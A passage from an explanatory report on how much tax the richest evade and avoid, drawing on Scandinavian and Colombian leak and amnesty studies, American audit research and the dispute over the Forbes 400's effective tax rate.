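| Top group's share of hidden wealth | 51.6% | 47.8% (amnesties) to 55.3% (HSBC) | 24% to 26% |
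| Share of offshore wealth undeclared | 90% | 85% to 95% | 24% to 26% |

The total affects the result far more than anything else does. The 12 and 40 percent figures match the lowest and highest scenarios that Alstadsæter and colleagues publish, and they consider 20 to 30 percent plausible. The low scenario ignores every haven except Switzerland, which is certainly wrong, since about half of the wealth in the Norwegian amnesty came from elsewhere. Alstadsæter and colleagues suggest treating it as a case where Scandinavians had declared about half of their offshore wealth. The high scenario may be closer to countries in continental Europe, whose residents hold more offshore than Scandinavians do.

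The calculation starts from a worldwide total of $5.6 trillion, which is at the low end of researchers' estimates. For 2007, the OECD estimated $5 trillion to $7 trillion, the Boston Consulting Group $7.3 trillion, and Palan, Murphy and Chavagneux about $12 trillion. Henry estimated $21 trillion to $32 trillion for 2010. Zucman's method leaves out property, art and other non-financial assets. If $12 trillion were right and Scandinavians owned the same fraction of it, the top group's evasion rate would be about 42 percent. Alstadsæter and colleagues checked the Scandinavian figure by scaling up the Scandinavian accounts at HSBC, which gives a similar $48 billion to $54 billion. But that check uses the same $5.6 trillion, so it supports the division between countries but not the total.

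The other gaps mostly make the estimate too low. It leaves out tax that people evaded on the money before sending it offshore and tax on hidden inheritances. It also misses rich Scandinavians who falsely claimed to live abroad. The estimate would be too high if HSBC's clients were unusually rich for an offshore bank, but the error is probably small, because over 99 percent of amnesty participants had used other banks and their hidden wealth was nearly as concentrated.

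### A test in Colombia

Scandinavians are honest taxpayers by international standards and have little wealth offshore, so the same pattern might not hold elsewhere. *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2021) examines Colombia, which has a wealth tax and a tax authority with much less information than Scandinavia's. Between 2015 and 2017, the government let people disclose hidden assets and fake debts for a penalty that rose from 10 to 13 percent. The researchers linked these disclosures to tax returns and to the Panama Papers, which were leaked midway through the scheme.

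The ICIJ database listed 1,751 people with a Colombian address, and the researchers found 1,208 of them in the tax records. They matched by name, which works better in Colombia than in most countries because many people use two given names and two surnames. They matched 82 percent of the people who appeared in the leak with all four names. Some of the unmatched people were children or foreign middlemen who had no Colombian tax return.

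| Position by wealth | Disclosed hidden wealth | Named in the Panama Papers | Disclosers' wealth that had been hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 0.5% | 0.09% | 30% |
| 99.5th to 99.9th percentile | 3.2% | 0.24% | 29% |
| 99.9th to 99.95th percentile | 13.2% | 0.87% | 30% |
| 99.95th to 99.99th percentile | 23.7% | 1.58% | 31% |
| Top 0.01 percent | 40.9% | 3.05% | 37% |

Disclosure rises even more steeply with wealth in Colombia than in Scandinavia, and the top group is large enough to make the comparison somewhat reliable. About 100 of its roughly 3,200 people were in the leak. The Panama Papers also provide a check on self-selection, because nobody volunteered to be in them. In both the disclosures and the leak, the top 0.01 percent are about 13 times as likely to appear as people between the 99.5th and 99.9th percentiles.

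The share of wealth that people hid is again nearly constant, at about 30 percent for most groups. It is somewhat higher at the very top, where disclosers had kept 32 percent of their wealth in hidden foreign assets, compared with 19 to 24 percent lower down. The top 0.01 percent accounted for 55 percent of all disclosed wealth.

The 40.9 percent figure depends on how people are ranked, however. When Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha rank people by the wealth they had reported before the scheme, only 24.7 percent of the top 0.01 percent are disclosers. The higher figure is better in principle because it uses people's true wealth where that is known. But it corrects the rank only of those who disclosed, so evaders who kept quiet are still ranked too low. Colombian wealth figures are also weaker than Scandinavian ones because they rely heavily on what taxpayers report. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha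 (2025), in *Behavioural Responses to Wealth Taxation*, found that Colombians immediately declared less wealth in response to a wealth tax. Drug fortunes are largely missing from the records. Entering Colombia's top 0.01 percent took only about $5.3 million, adjusted for local prices, so this group is less rich than its Scandinavian counterpart.

The study has no counterpart to the 25 percent estimate, but it does show that hidden wealth had lowered people's taxes. People who disclosed hidden wealth in 2015 later reported about 49 percent more net wealth and paid 39 percent more income tax, relative to wealthy taxpayers who never disclosed anything, according to slides on the study (Londoño-Vélez 2021, *Wealth Taxation in Developing Countries*).

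The timing of the leak also let researchers see how evaders responded to the threat of detection. Londoño-Vélez compared 504 wealth-tax payers named in the Panama Papers with 58,979 who were not, before and after the news broke in April 2016. The leak made those named 27 percentage points more likely to disclose hidden wealth; the average disclosure rate among the others was about 3 percent. This effect includes both the publicity and the government's letters asking people in the leak for documents about their offshore activities.

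By the end of the scheme, 453 of the 1,208 matched people, or 37.5 percent, had disclosed hidden wealth, so at least that share of Mossack Fonseca's Colombian customers had been evading tax. The others may have been using their companies legally or may have kept their wealth hidden.

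## How steeply does evasion rise once the sources are combined?

American random audits found that the top 0.01 percent by income left out 0.6 percent of their income. The Scandinavian estimate from leaked records is that the top 0.01 percent by wealth evaded about a quarter of the tax they owed. Both could be right, because they come from different countries and measure different things. But American examiners may also have missed offshore accounts. Guyton and colleagues could test whether they had, because the IRS had audited some Americans at random before they disclosed a foreign account.

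### Accounts that examiners missed

In 2008, the IRS and the US Justice Department began pursuing Americans with undeclared foreign accounts. They took legal action against foreign banks, which handed over customer records. From 2009, the IRS also let people avoid prosecution by disclosing past evasion and paying a penalty. Others came forward more quietly by filing their first FBAR, a form that Americans with more than $10,000 abroad have had to file since the 1970s.

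The researchers built two lists of probable evaders from these events. One contains 50,020 people who joined the disclosure programmes between 2009 and 2015, and the other 31,752 people with US addresses who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. The researchers then looked for people on these lists whom the IRS had audited at random before they came forward.

| Who later disclosed | Randomly audited beforehand | Flagged by the examiner |
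|---|---|---|
| First-time FBAR filers, any foreign account | 187 | Fewer than 5 |
| First-time FBAR filers with a haven account, audited after examiners began checking the form | 41 | Fewer than 5 |
| Disclosure programme participants whose foreign accounts the examiner checked | 98 | Fewer than 5 |

The 41 people with haven accounts are a better test than the largest group, the 187, which includes accounts outside tax havens whose owners may just not have known about the form. Examiners flagged at most four of the 41, about one in ten, even though they were supposed to check.

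The test somewhat understates how often examiners find hidden accounts, because someone whose account came to light in a random audit would have started filing the form then and could not appear later as a first-time filer. The researchers therefore also looked at everybody in the random audits. Examiners found undeclared accounts in only a tiny share of cases, yet nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent by income appear on one of the two lists. The true share of evaders must have been higher, because the lists leave out people who never disclosed their accounts.

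The top 0.01 percent by income owned 21 percent of the $124 billion that the first-time filers disclosed, compared with about 7 percent of all wealth.

Court records help explain why examiners found so little. In 78 percent of 178 prosecutions for offshore evasion, the owner held the assets through at least one shell company or trust, and in 35 percent through several. These are probably among the worst cases, but an examiner working from the owner's return and records would have had little chance of finding an account held this way.

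### What targeted audits found

Between 2007 and 2013, the IRS's targeted audits covered about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent by reported income each year. Examiners recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax for this group. Even if the other 83 percent had paid everything they owed, the group would have evaded at least 1.2 percent of its tax. Estimates from random audits implied that the group evaded less than 0.05 percent.

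Random audits therefore found far less evasion in the entire group than targeted audits found in a sixth of it. Few people at this level were randomly audited, so chance could explain part of the difference, and Guyton and colleagues say the gap may not be statistically significant. But the minimum of 1.2 percent assumes that targeted audits caught every evader. If they caught only half of the evasion, the true figure would be twice as high, and the researchers conclude with high confidence that the random audits are inconsistent with that figure.

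Examiners may also have asked for too much. Taxpayers in the top 0.01 percent dispute more than half of the extra tax that examiners recommend, compared with 10 to 20 percent in the bottom 90 percent. Even if they got two-thirds of the total cancelled, the remaining 0.4 percent would still be eight times the figure from random audits. UNC Tax Center's *New Research Suggests IRS Underestimates Tax Evasion by Wealthiest Filers* questions other parts of the study but describes the large recoveries from specialised audits as the study's best evidence that ordinary examiners cannot handle complex structures.

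### Two schemes used by business owners

Examiners also missed evasion inside pass-through businesses, whose own returns they rarely examined. To find out who was responsible, the researchers used disclosures of two schemes that the IRS considers likely to be abusive.

The first is micro-captive insurance. A captive is an insurance company that belongs to the business it insures, and many are legitimate. Suppose a woman owns a chain of car dealerships, organised as an S corporation, that makes $5 million a year. She sets up a small insurer in Bermuda, and the dealerships pay it a $1 million premium. They deduct the premium as a business expense, which reduces her taxable profit to $4 million and saves her up to $370,000 at the top federal rate of 37 percent. The insurer pays no income tax in Bermuda. The deduction is valid if the policy covers a real risk at a fair price. If the policy covers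 something that will never happen, the premium is just a transfer to her own company, and the deduction is invalid.

In 2016 the IRS required participants in a class of these arrangements to identify themselves, and 12,874 S corporation owners did so for tax years 2017 to 2020. In an internal review, the IRS judged most of the arrangements abusive.

The second scheme is the syndicated conservation easement, in which investors share an inflated deduction for giving up development rights on land. The partnership that owns the land tells each investor their share of the deduction, which they claim on their own return. For 2017 to 2020, 26,117 taxpayers disclosed that they had taken part. In 2018 the deduction was larger than the investment in all but 1.8 percent of disclosures, and the total claimed was about $9 billion, up from about $6 billion in 2016. Because some people might own a small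 part of such a partnership through a fund without knowing it, the researchers left out owners with very small stakes. Their results barely changed when they raised the minimum stake from 0.01 to 1 percent.

Participation in micro-captives and easements rises sharply with income, even within the top 1 percent. It remains uncommon and never exceeds about 2.5 percent of any income group for micro-captives or 3.5 percent for easements. Almost all of the high participation in micro-captives at the top comes from owners of large S corporations, the same owners who looked most compliant in the random audits of S corporations.

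This suggests that those audits missed some evasion by the richest owners, though it doesn't show how much. The audits covered 2003 and 2004, while the disclosures came more than a decade later, and some of the disclosed arrangements may have been lawful.

### Adding the missing income

No random sample covers all these kinds of evasion. Guyton and colleagues therefore start with the income that examiners found in random audits and add estimates of what the examiners missed offshore and in pass-through businesses. Because the evidence for these estimates is thin, they use three sets of assumptions.

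| Assumption | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' wealth in tax havens, 2007 | $750 billion | $1,058 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Share of it hidden from the IRS | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Taxable return on hidden wealth | 4.65% | 6% | 11% |
| Share of hidden wealth owned by the top 0.01 percent | 23% | 35% | 52% |
| Pass-through business profit left out | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Capital gains received through pass-throughs left out | 0% | 5% | 10% |
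| Dividends and interest received through pass-throughs left out | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Who left out the business profit | As in the S corporation audits | In proportion to reported profit | In proportion to reported profit |

The offshore calculation works like the Scandinavian one. The benchmark assumes that 95 percent of $1,058 billion in offshore wealth is hidden and earns 6 percent a year, which gives about $60 billion of hidden income annually. The low assumptions give about $29 billion and the high ones $165 billion. The high estimate assumes that rich people held exactly 10 percent of their wealth offshore, although the consultancy it relies on said "less than 10%". It also assumes an 11 percent return, which is what American banks earned on their shareholders' equity in 2007. That seems high for portfolios with about a quarter of their assets in bank deposits.

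The weakest part of the offshore estimate is how it divides hidden wealth among income groups. Americans who disclosed offshore accounts were probably less rich than those who kept theirs hidden, so the benchmark gives equal weight to the disclosed accounts and to the Scandinavian distribution. But the Scandinavian distribution ranks people by wealth and the American one by income. Later reports from foreign banks, covering 2015 to 2018, show that the top 0.01 percent of Americans by income owned about 33 percent of the haven wealth held by individuals and partnerships, which is close to the benchmark.

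For pass-through businesses, how under-reporting is divided among owners matters more than the total. The low estimate assumes that under-reporting falls steeply as owners get richer, as the S corporation audits found. The benchmark estimate attributes that fall to poor detection and assumes that owners at every income level leave out the same 20 percent of their profit. This assumption accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates of pass-through evasion. To avoid double counting, the researchers also removed 57.6 percent of the pass-through under-reporting found in the individual audits, which came from the few cases where examiners had opened the business's return.

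The table shows the results before any DCE correction for what lenient examiners missed. The last row is approximate because it is calculated from the published shares of income and unreported income.

| | Random audits alone | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent's share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Top 1 percent's under-reporting rate | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
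| Top 0.01 percent's share of all unreported income | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Top 0.01 percent's under-reporting rate | 0.6% | about 3% | about 10% | about 20% |

The top 1 percent's under-reporting rate at least doubles under all three sets of assumptions. In the benchmark, pass-through businesses contribute about $130 billion for 2007 and offshore accounts about $60 billion. If the crackdown had ended offshore evasion completely, the top 1 percent's rate would still be 4.3 percent under the low assumptions.

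The estimates also leave out some evasion. They measure unreported income, so they exclude conservation easements, which reduce tax through a charitable deduction without reducing income.

### Does the rate keep rising at the very top?

In the benchmark, the under-reporting rate rises into the top 1 percent, then falls slightly within the top 0.1 percent. The published shares imply rates of roughly 9 to 11 percent for every group above the 99.5th percentile, compared with about 5 percent for the bottom 99 percent of taxpayers. The rate stops rising because most of the income the benchmark adds is business profit, while people in the top 0.1 percent receive most of their pass-through income as capital gains, dividends and interest. The researchers assume that owners under-report these much less.

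With the low assumptions, the rate falls earlier, within the top 0.5 percent, and the top 1 percent as a whole evade at about the same rate as everybody else. Only the high assumptions produce a steep rise at the very top. The claim that evasion rises steeply among the richest is therefore well supported for offshore concealment and for participation in the two schemes, where lists of participants show it directly, but it is much less certain for total evasion.

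The benchmark also assumes that business owners leave out the same share of their profit however rich they are, so a dentist with one S corporation and a billionaire with twenty each leave out a fifth. Total evasion rises with income mainly because richer people receive more of their income as profit from such businesses, and partly because of offshore accounts.

Adding the DCE correction raises all the rates and makes those at the top harder to measure. With the benchmark DCE allocation alone, the top 1 percent fail to report 12.4 percent of their income. Adding offshore and pass-through evasion raises this to 14.1, 17.1 or 21.8 percent. With benchmark assumptions throughout, the rate is about 10 percent for the bottom 90 percent and 16 percent at the 99th percentile, and it stays flat or falls above that. But changing only how the DCE amount is divided between income groups moves the rate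 in the top 0.1 percent by about 10 percentage points.

Higher figures still circulate. In the study's first draft, from March 2021, Guyton and colleagues estimated that more than 20 percent of the top 1 percent's income went unreported. The figure soon appeared in a Senate hearing as a claim that the richest 1 percent evade about 20 percent of their tax, which is different from the share of income they don't report.

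### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter attribute about 18 percent of unreported income to the top 1 percent throughout the period covered by their estimates of American income inequality. Guyton and colleagues' estimates with DCE range from 21.9 to 39.4 percent. In a critical 2021 comment on the first draft, Auten and Splinter did not dispute that random audits miss offshore and pass-through evasion, but they argued that the methods used to estimate it were biased upward.

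Auten and Splinter's best argument concerns detection-controlled estimation (DCE). The draft used Johns and Slemrod's multipliers, which roughly tripled the unreported income that examiners had found. But an examiner who found a very large amount was probably strict and missed little. Tripling that amount adds income that never existed and pushes the taxpayer into the top 1 percent. Auten and Splinter therefore proposed multipliers that range from 8 for people with very little detected under-reporting to 1 for people with the most, which lowers the estimate for the top 1 percent.

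They also thought 15 percent was a better estimate than 20 percent for pass-through businesses, and that the offshore figures predated the crackdown. They added that the estimated total exceeded the amounts in the national accounts by about half. They say that audit data support their own distribution, and Splinter says in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020) that his approach conforms with special audit studies.

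Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, replied that detection-controlled estimation (DCE) biases estimates in both directions. Suppose that one examiner in ten finds all the evasion and the other nine find a fifth of it. Together they find 28 percent, so the average multiplier is about 3.6. That is far too high for the strict examiner's taxpayers, who should have a multiplier of 1. It is too low for the other taxpayers, who should have a multiplier of 5, and there are nine times as many of them. When the researchers applied smaller multipliers to larger amounts of detected evasion, the estimate for the top 1 percent fell if they treated all income as one total. It stayed about the same or rose if they treated each kind of income separately, as the official method does.

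On pass-through businesses, Reck and colleagues found that the lower evasion rates from the S corporation audits had been calculated with the wrong denominator, profits plus losses, with the losses counted as positive. Dividing unreported income by net profit gives a rate of about 19 percent. They also argued that the national accounts make an explicit allowance for evasion only on wages and proprietors' income, where the accounts' figures roughly match their own. For proprietors in 2012, the accounts include an allowance of $561 billion, and the researchers estimate $630 billion. They conceded that they could not measure how much the crackdown had reduced offshore evasion.

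The argument about DCE is unresolved. Guyton and colleagues later replaced the multipliers with a simpler allocation, and their headline rate for the top 1 percent fell to about 17 percent, which partly vindicates the critics. But 18 percent is probably too low an estimate of the top 1 percent's share, because it relies on audits that missed most of the hidden accounts we can check, and those accounts belonged disproportionately to people at the top. The true share probably lies between roughly 22 and 39 percent, but the evidence doesn't show where in that range.

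According to Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) in *Income Inequality in the United States*, the treatment of evasion accounts for only 5 percent of their disagreement with Auten and Splinter about the rise in the top 1 percent's income share since 1979. More recent work also weakens any claim that the rich evade more on the same kind of income. John Iselin and Daniel Reck think the top 1 percent plausibly misreport pass-through income at 0.3 to 1.0 times the rate of everybody else, according to TaxProf Blog's *Iselin and Reck*.

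### What happened when secrecy weakened

The American crackdown had a limited effect at first. The $124 billion that first-time filers reported by 2011 was about 12 percent of the wealth Americans had probably concealed in 2007. A much larger change came in 2014, when foreign banks began to report to the IRS under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). These reports show that Americans held about $2 trillion in tax havens between 2015 and 2018. Many of the owners may now be paying tax on that money, and the reports make it easier for the IRS to catch those who are not.

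FATCA's reporting rules do not apply to financial institutions themselves, so an evader can escape them by turning a shell company into a "shell bank." Guyton and colleagues note that nobody knows how common this is. Evaders can also switch to pass-through businesses, whose audit rate fell by more than 80 percent between 2011 and 2019, to about one return in 2,000, even as these businesses supplied a growing share of top incomes. Evasion through them may well have grown while offshore evasion shrank, but there are no good data on either trend.

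Outside the US, more than 100 countries now automatically exchange information about foreign accounts under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which began in 2017. But the wealth held in tax havens has stayed broadly stable as a share of world GDP since 2001, according to *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the EU Tax Observatory. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) puts it at about 7 percent of households' net financial wealth throughout. Some of it has moved from Switzerland to Asian financial centres, the United Kingdom and the United States, and a growing share belongs to people in developing countries.

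These totals include declared wealth, so they do not measure how much evasion remains. The charity Oxfam (2026) puts untaxed offshore wealth at roughly 2 to 4 percent of world GDP since 2018. If 90 percent of the $5.6 trillion in tax havens in 2007 was undeclared, the undeclared part equaled about 9 percent of world GDP. This suggests that evasion fell by more than half, although the two figures come from different methods. The decline has slowed since 2018. Down To Earth's *Untaxed wealth hidden offshore by richest 0.1%* (2026) reports Oxfam's estimate of $3.55 trillion in untaxed offshore wealth for 2024, but this is a projection because Oxfam has no data on the untaxed share after 2022. Progress has also been uneven, because many poorer countries, particularly in Africa and the Middle East, do not take part in the CRS.

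If evaders switched to legal ways of paying less, ending secrecy would raise little extra tax. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues tested this for Norway in *Tax Evasion and Tax Avoidance* (2022) by following people who had disclosed hidden assets in the amnesty. The participants' tax payments rose by about 30 percent when they disclosed and stayed higher in later years, and the researchers found no sign that they had begun to avoid more tax legally. Because the participants chose to come forward, this result may not hold for evaders whom the authorities catch. It also doesn't show that the participants avoided little tax, since some may already have been using every legal method they wanted.

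## How much tax do the richest avoid within the law?

Random audits and leaked records are of little use for measuring lawful avoidance, because an accurate tax return can still report very little income. Economists instead use the effective tax rate, which is all taxes paid divided by income. The result depends heavily on what the researcher counts as income. For the richest Americans, that choice can determine whether they appear to pay a higher or a lower rate than everybody else.

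### Matching the Forbes 400 to their tax returns

The IRS does not keep a record of what people own, so Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, started from Forbes magazine's annual list of the 400 richest Americans. Using names, birth dates and home states, they found the tax returns, including estate and gift tax returns, of 98 percent of the people listed between 2010 and 2020. For 2019 they also linked 69 private corporations, about 1,200 S corporations and nearly 12,000 partnerships to their owners on the list.

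The study's main group is the wealthiest 0.0002 percent of households, or roughly the top 400. It contained 367 households in 2018 to 2020, with an average wealth of $8 billion. This group is one-fiftieth the size of the top 0.01 percent by wealth, so the results describe a much narrower group than the Scandinavian and Colombian studies did.

The researchers divide a person's taxes by what they call economic income, which consists of her wages, her share of her companies' profits, whether or not it is paid out, and half of the capital gains she makes by selling assets. They count taxes paid to all governments, at home and abroad, and assign each company's corporate tax to its shareholders.

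| Taxes as a share of economic income, 2018–2020 | Whole population | Top 400 by wealth | Top 100 by wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income and payroll taxes | 20.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Corporate taxes | 1.7% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Estate and gift taxes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Property and sales taxes | 7.9% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Total | 30.2% | 23.8% | 22.0% |

Balkir and colleagues also compare the top 400 with the highest-paid workers, whose tax rate they estimate at about 45 percent. They added the top federal income tax rate of 37 percent, Medicare taxes of 3.8 percent and about 5 percent for state income tax, rather than measuring what these workers paid. The total ignores deductions and is probably somewhat too high as an average rate.

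The 23.8 percent rate is also an estimate, mainly because private companies do not publish their profits. The researchers estimated private corporations' profits by multiplying the dividends that people reported by 13.5, the ratio of profit to dividends in the 69 linked companies. Under their alternative assumptions, the rate ranges from 21.7 to 26.4 percent.

### How income stays off the owner's tax return

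In 2018 to 2020, the average household in the top 400 had economic income of $452 million a year but reported only $189 million, or about 42 percent, on its tax returns. For the whole population, the share of economic income reported is about 70 percent.

Much of the difference comes from profit that companies keep. Most large American companies are C corporations, which pay tax on their own profits. Their shareholders pay personal tax only on the dividends they receive. Listed companies owned by the top 400 paid out 19 percent of their pre-tax profits as dividends, and private C corporations paid out 7 percent. Corporate tax on the listed companies fell from 27.8 percent of their profits in 2010–2013 to 16.1 percent in 2018–2020, after Congress cut the federal rate from 35 to 21 percent.

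Shareholders also gain when the share price rises, but American law taxes the gain only when they sell. The taxable income of the people who made up the top 400 in 2019 was about a third of the increase in their wealth since 2010. If an owner never sells, the income tax on the gain disappears at her death, because her heirs can treat the shares as if they had bought them at that day's price. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, reports that trillions of dollars of gains permanently escape tax.

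Owners of S corporations and partnerships cannot defer tax by leaving money in the firm, because each year's profit passes to their own tax returns. But they report the firm's taxable profit, which can be far lower than the profit in its accounts. Suppose a partnership spends $100 million on equipment that will last ten years and earns $25 million a year from it. Its accounts spread the cost over the ten years and show a profit of $15 million in each. Under a rule called full expensing, which Congress enacted in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, the partnership can deduct the whole cost at once and report a loss of $75 million in the first year. An owner who takes an active part in the business can deduct her share of this loss from her salary and dividends.

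Large firms have to file a form that reconciles their accounts with their taxable profit, so Balkir and colleagues could check whether tax losses reflected real losses. In 2019, the partnerships that reported tax losses to the top 400 had about $1.10 of profit in their accounts for every dollar of tax loss. For S corporations with tax losses, the figure was 72 cents. Other rules have a similar effect, including write-offs for owners of sports clubs, property and oil wells. As a group, the top 400 reported negative business income from 2018 to 2020.

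Most of these deductions postpone tax. In the example, the partnership has nothing left to deduct after the first year, so it must report $25 million of income a year for tax while its accounts still show $15 million. McBride argues in *US Effective Tax Rates Remain Highly Progressive, Despite Some Economists' Claims* that the low rates after 2017 may therefore be temporary. He has a point, though an owner who keeps buying equipment can keep postponing the tax, and a long delay is worth a lot of money.

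The federal estate tax, at 40 percent on large fortunes, should collect some of what the income tax misses. Members of the top 400 who died unmarried paid 6.8 percent of the wealth Forbes had estimated for them. Their executors declared estates worth 39 percent of the Forbes figure. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, left 45 percent of the declared estate taxable, and the government took 39 percent of that. Those who died married paid 0.8 percent of their wealth, because a spouse inherits free of tax. Balkir and colleagues think the gap between the declared estates and the Forbes figures probably reflects techniques for undervaluing assets. Forbes may also have overestimated some private fortunes.

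### Special allocations in partnerships

A partnership can also divide its profits and deductions in ways that save tax. An ordinary company pays the same dividend on every share of the same class, but partners can agree to give one of them more of a particular kind of income or deduction than his stake would suggest. Tax lawyers call this a special allocation.

Suppose a wealthy investor and a university each put $50 million into a partnership that buys an office building. The university pays no income tax, so it has no use for deductions for the building's depreciation. The partners can assign all the deductions to the investor and give the university more of something else, such as the early rent. The law allows this only if the arrangement has real economic effect, which broadly means that the investor must also bear the loss if the building loses value. Lawyers draft partnership agreements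 to pass this test.

Guyton and colleagues cite an estimate by Michael Love (2024) that special allocations are worth about $20 billion a year, with 29 percent, which would be about $5.8 billion, going to the top 0.01 percent by income. Balkir and colleagues use Love's estimate of carried interest, the share of a fund's gains that its managers receive as pay. The law mostly taxes carried interest at the lower rate for capital gains. Love put it at $74 billion of income a year in 2018 to 2020, with about a third going to the top 0.01 percent by income.

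### How the definition of income changes the answer

Researchers can report very different tax rates for the same person, as an invented example shows. A founder owns shares worth $10 billion in a listed company. Her share of its profit this year is $500 million, on which the company pays $100 million in corporate tax. The company pays her a dividend of $40 million, on which she owes $10 million in tax, and keeps the remaining $360 million. She takes no salary and sells nothing. Over the year the share price rises by 10 percent, so her shares gain $1 billion.

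Her taxes come to $110 million, counting the corporate tax. The table shows this as a share of four possible measures of what she has, next to Balkir and colleagues' figures for real people. The third row uses the economists Haig and Simons' definition of income, which is consumption plus the change in wealth. The researchers add back the taxes paid so that this measure can be compared with taxes.

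| Taxes divided by | Founder in the illustration | Top 400 by wealth | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income reported on tax returns, 2018–2020 | 275% | 57.1% | 43.9% |
| Economic income, 2018–2020 | 22% | 23.8% | 30.2% |
| Haig-Simons income, 2010–2019 | 10% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| Wealth, 2018–2020 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 5.6% |

The first row makes the rich look heavily taxed because it counts the corporate tax their companies paid but leaves out most of the profit that was taxed, which is how the founder can have a rate of 275 percent. Hodge's *The Super-Rich Pay Super-Amounts of Taxes, New Treasury Report Finds* divides an earlier version of the same tax data by reported income and gets a rate of nearly 60 percent for the wealthiest Americans. When it counts only federal income and payroll taxes, which people pay on the income they report, the rate rises from 22 percent for the average household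 to 30 percent for the top 0.01 percent by wealth, then falls to 21 percent for the top 0.0002 percent.

On the Haig-Simons measure, the top 400 pay almost the same rate as the population as a whole. This is partly because ordinary households also have untaxed gains on their houses and pensions, and partly because most of the years covered came before the 2017 tax cut, when the top 400 also paid about 30 percent of their economic income.

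McBride objects that economic income counts money owners have not received, since a company may need to retain its profits to grow and shareholders cannot spend them. This is a reasonable objection to calling the profits "income" in everyday speech. But reported income is a poor basis for measuring lawful avoidance, which works largely by keeping income off the return. Someone who avoided all personal tax by reporting no income would be left out of the comparison.

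### The dispute over the 24 percent

David Splinter, who also disputed the evasion estimates, works at the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimate the effects of tax bills for Congress. He recalculated the tax rate for the top 400 as 38 percent, compared with 25 percent for the whole population. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts his figures and lists how many percentage points each correction adds.

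The largest correction, worth 8 points, concerns family fortunes. Forbes may list a fortune under one person's name when siblings and children own part of it. If researchers credit that person with the profits on the whole fortune but count only that person's taxes, the tax rate comes out too low. This is a fair objection for listed companies, because Balkir and colleagues took people's stakes in them from Forbes. It is weaker for private firms, because the researchers estimated those profits for 2019 from the tax returns of the people they had matched. To add 8 points, the correction must remove about a quarter of the group's income, but listed companies supply only about a third of the total. If the error were confined to listed shares, relatives would have to own around three-quarters of the shares credited to the group, which seems too high a share.

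Another 3 points come from capital gains. Balkir and colleagues added half of the gains that people had realised and paid tax on, though Cato describes these as unrealised gains counted on top of profits. The researchers report that leaving out both the pure price gains and the tax on them hardly changes the rate. Leaving out the gains but keeping the tax raises the rate by about 3 points, which seems to be what the correction does.

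The correction for state and local taxes, also worth 3 points, is more convincing. Balkir and colleagues took their figures for these taxes from federal returns. Since 2018, federal law has sharply limited the deduction for them, so taxpayers have less reason to report the full amount. With this correction alone, the top 400 would pay about 27 percent.

Splinter also lowers the rate for the whole population from 30 to 25 percent by counting benefits such as Social Security as income and subtracting refundable tax credits from taxes. That change alone would nearly close the gap with the billionaires' rate. In *Why do billionaires pay much less tax than the average American?*, Zucman replies that treating benefits as negative taxes lowers the rate for the working class but barely changes it for the middle class.

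The Cato Institute also objects that workers may bear much of the corporate tax through lower wages, in which case researchers should not assign all of it to shareholders. Cato then drops both the corporate tax and undistributed profits from the calculation, which raises the top 400's rate. But the profits would still belong to the owners even if workers bore the tax. Removing only the tax would lower the rate by up to 9 percentage points, and Balkir and colleagues note that shifting some of the tax to workers widens the gap.

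The other objection is that the rich give a lot away. The top 400 gave 11 percent of their economic income to charity each year, and counting these gifts as taxes would raise their tax rate to 35 percent. Cato's figure, which also includes bequests and Splinter's corrections, is 73 percent. Gifts are part of what the rich contribute to society, but donors choose the amount and the recipient, so gifts are a poor measure of how much tax people avoid.

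The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated a higher rate, with the top 0.01 percent by income paying 34 percent in federal taxes in 2019. The estimate was the subject of a Senate hearing in 2024. Zaretsky reports in *Daily Deduction Wyden Disputes JCT Numbers On Taxes Paid By The Wealthy* that Senator Ron Wyden criticised the figure for ignoring "buy-borrow-die", in which people hold assets until death and borrow against them to pay for their spending.

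The 34 percent and 24 percent figures cover different groups, so they do not directly contradict each other. The Committee ranked about 16,000 households by income, and people with very high income in a given year have often just sold something and paid tax on it. It did not publish a rate for the few hundred richest. Equitable Growth's *The 'funny math' of top U.S. tax rates* (2025) checks whether the individual income tax part of the 34 percent, which was 30.6 percent, is consistent with a low rate for the richest. If the 400 richest families pay 10 percent or less, the rest of the group must pay 35 percent or more to produce that average. This seems implausible when the top federal rate is 37 percent on wages and much lower on long-term capital gains. The article also notes that the Committee's method mirrors one that Auten and Splinter developed, so the Committee's rate and Splinter's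 are not independent estimates.

It is well established, and both sides agree, that the wealthiest Americans pay a lower tax rate than the highest earners. According to Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), Splinter estimates a rate of 45 percent for the top 0.01 percent by income, and accepts that his lower rate for the top 400 suggests a modest decline at the very top when researchers rank people by wealth. He finds this unsurprising because the system taxes income, not wealth. The claim that the wealthiest pay a lower rate than the average American is plausible for 2018 to 2020, but it depends on how researchers treat benefits and missing state taxes.

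### Founders in California

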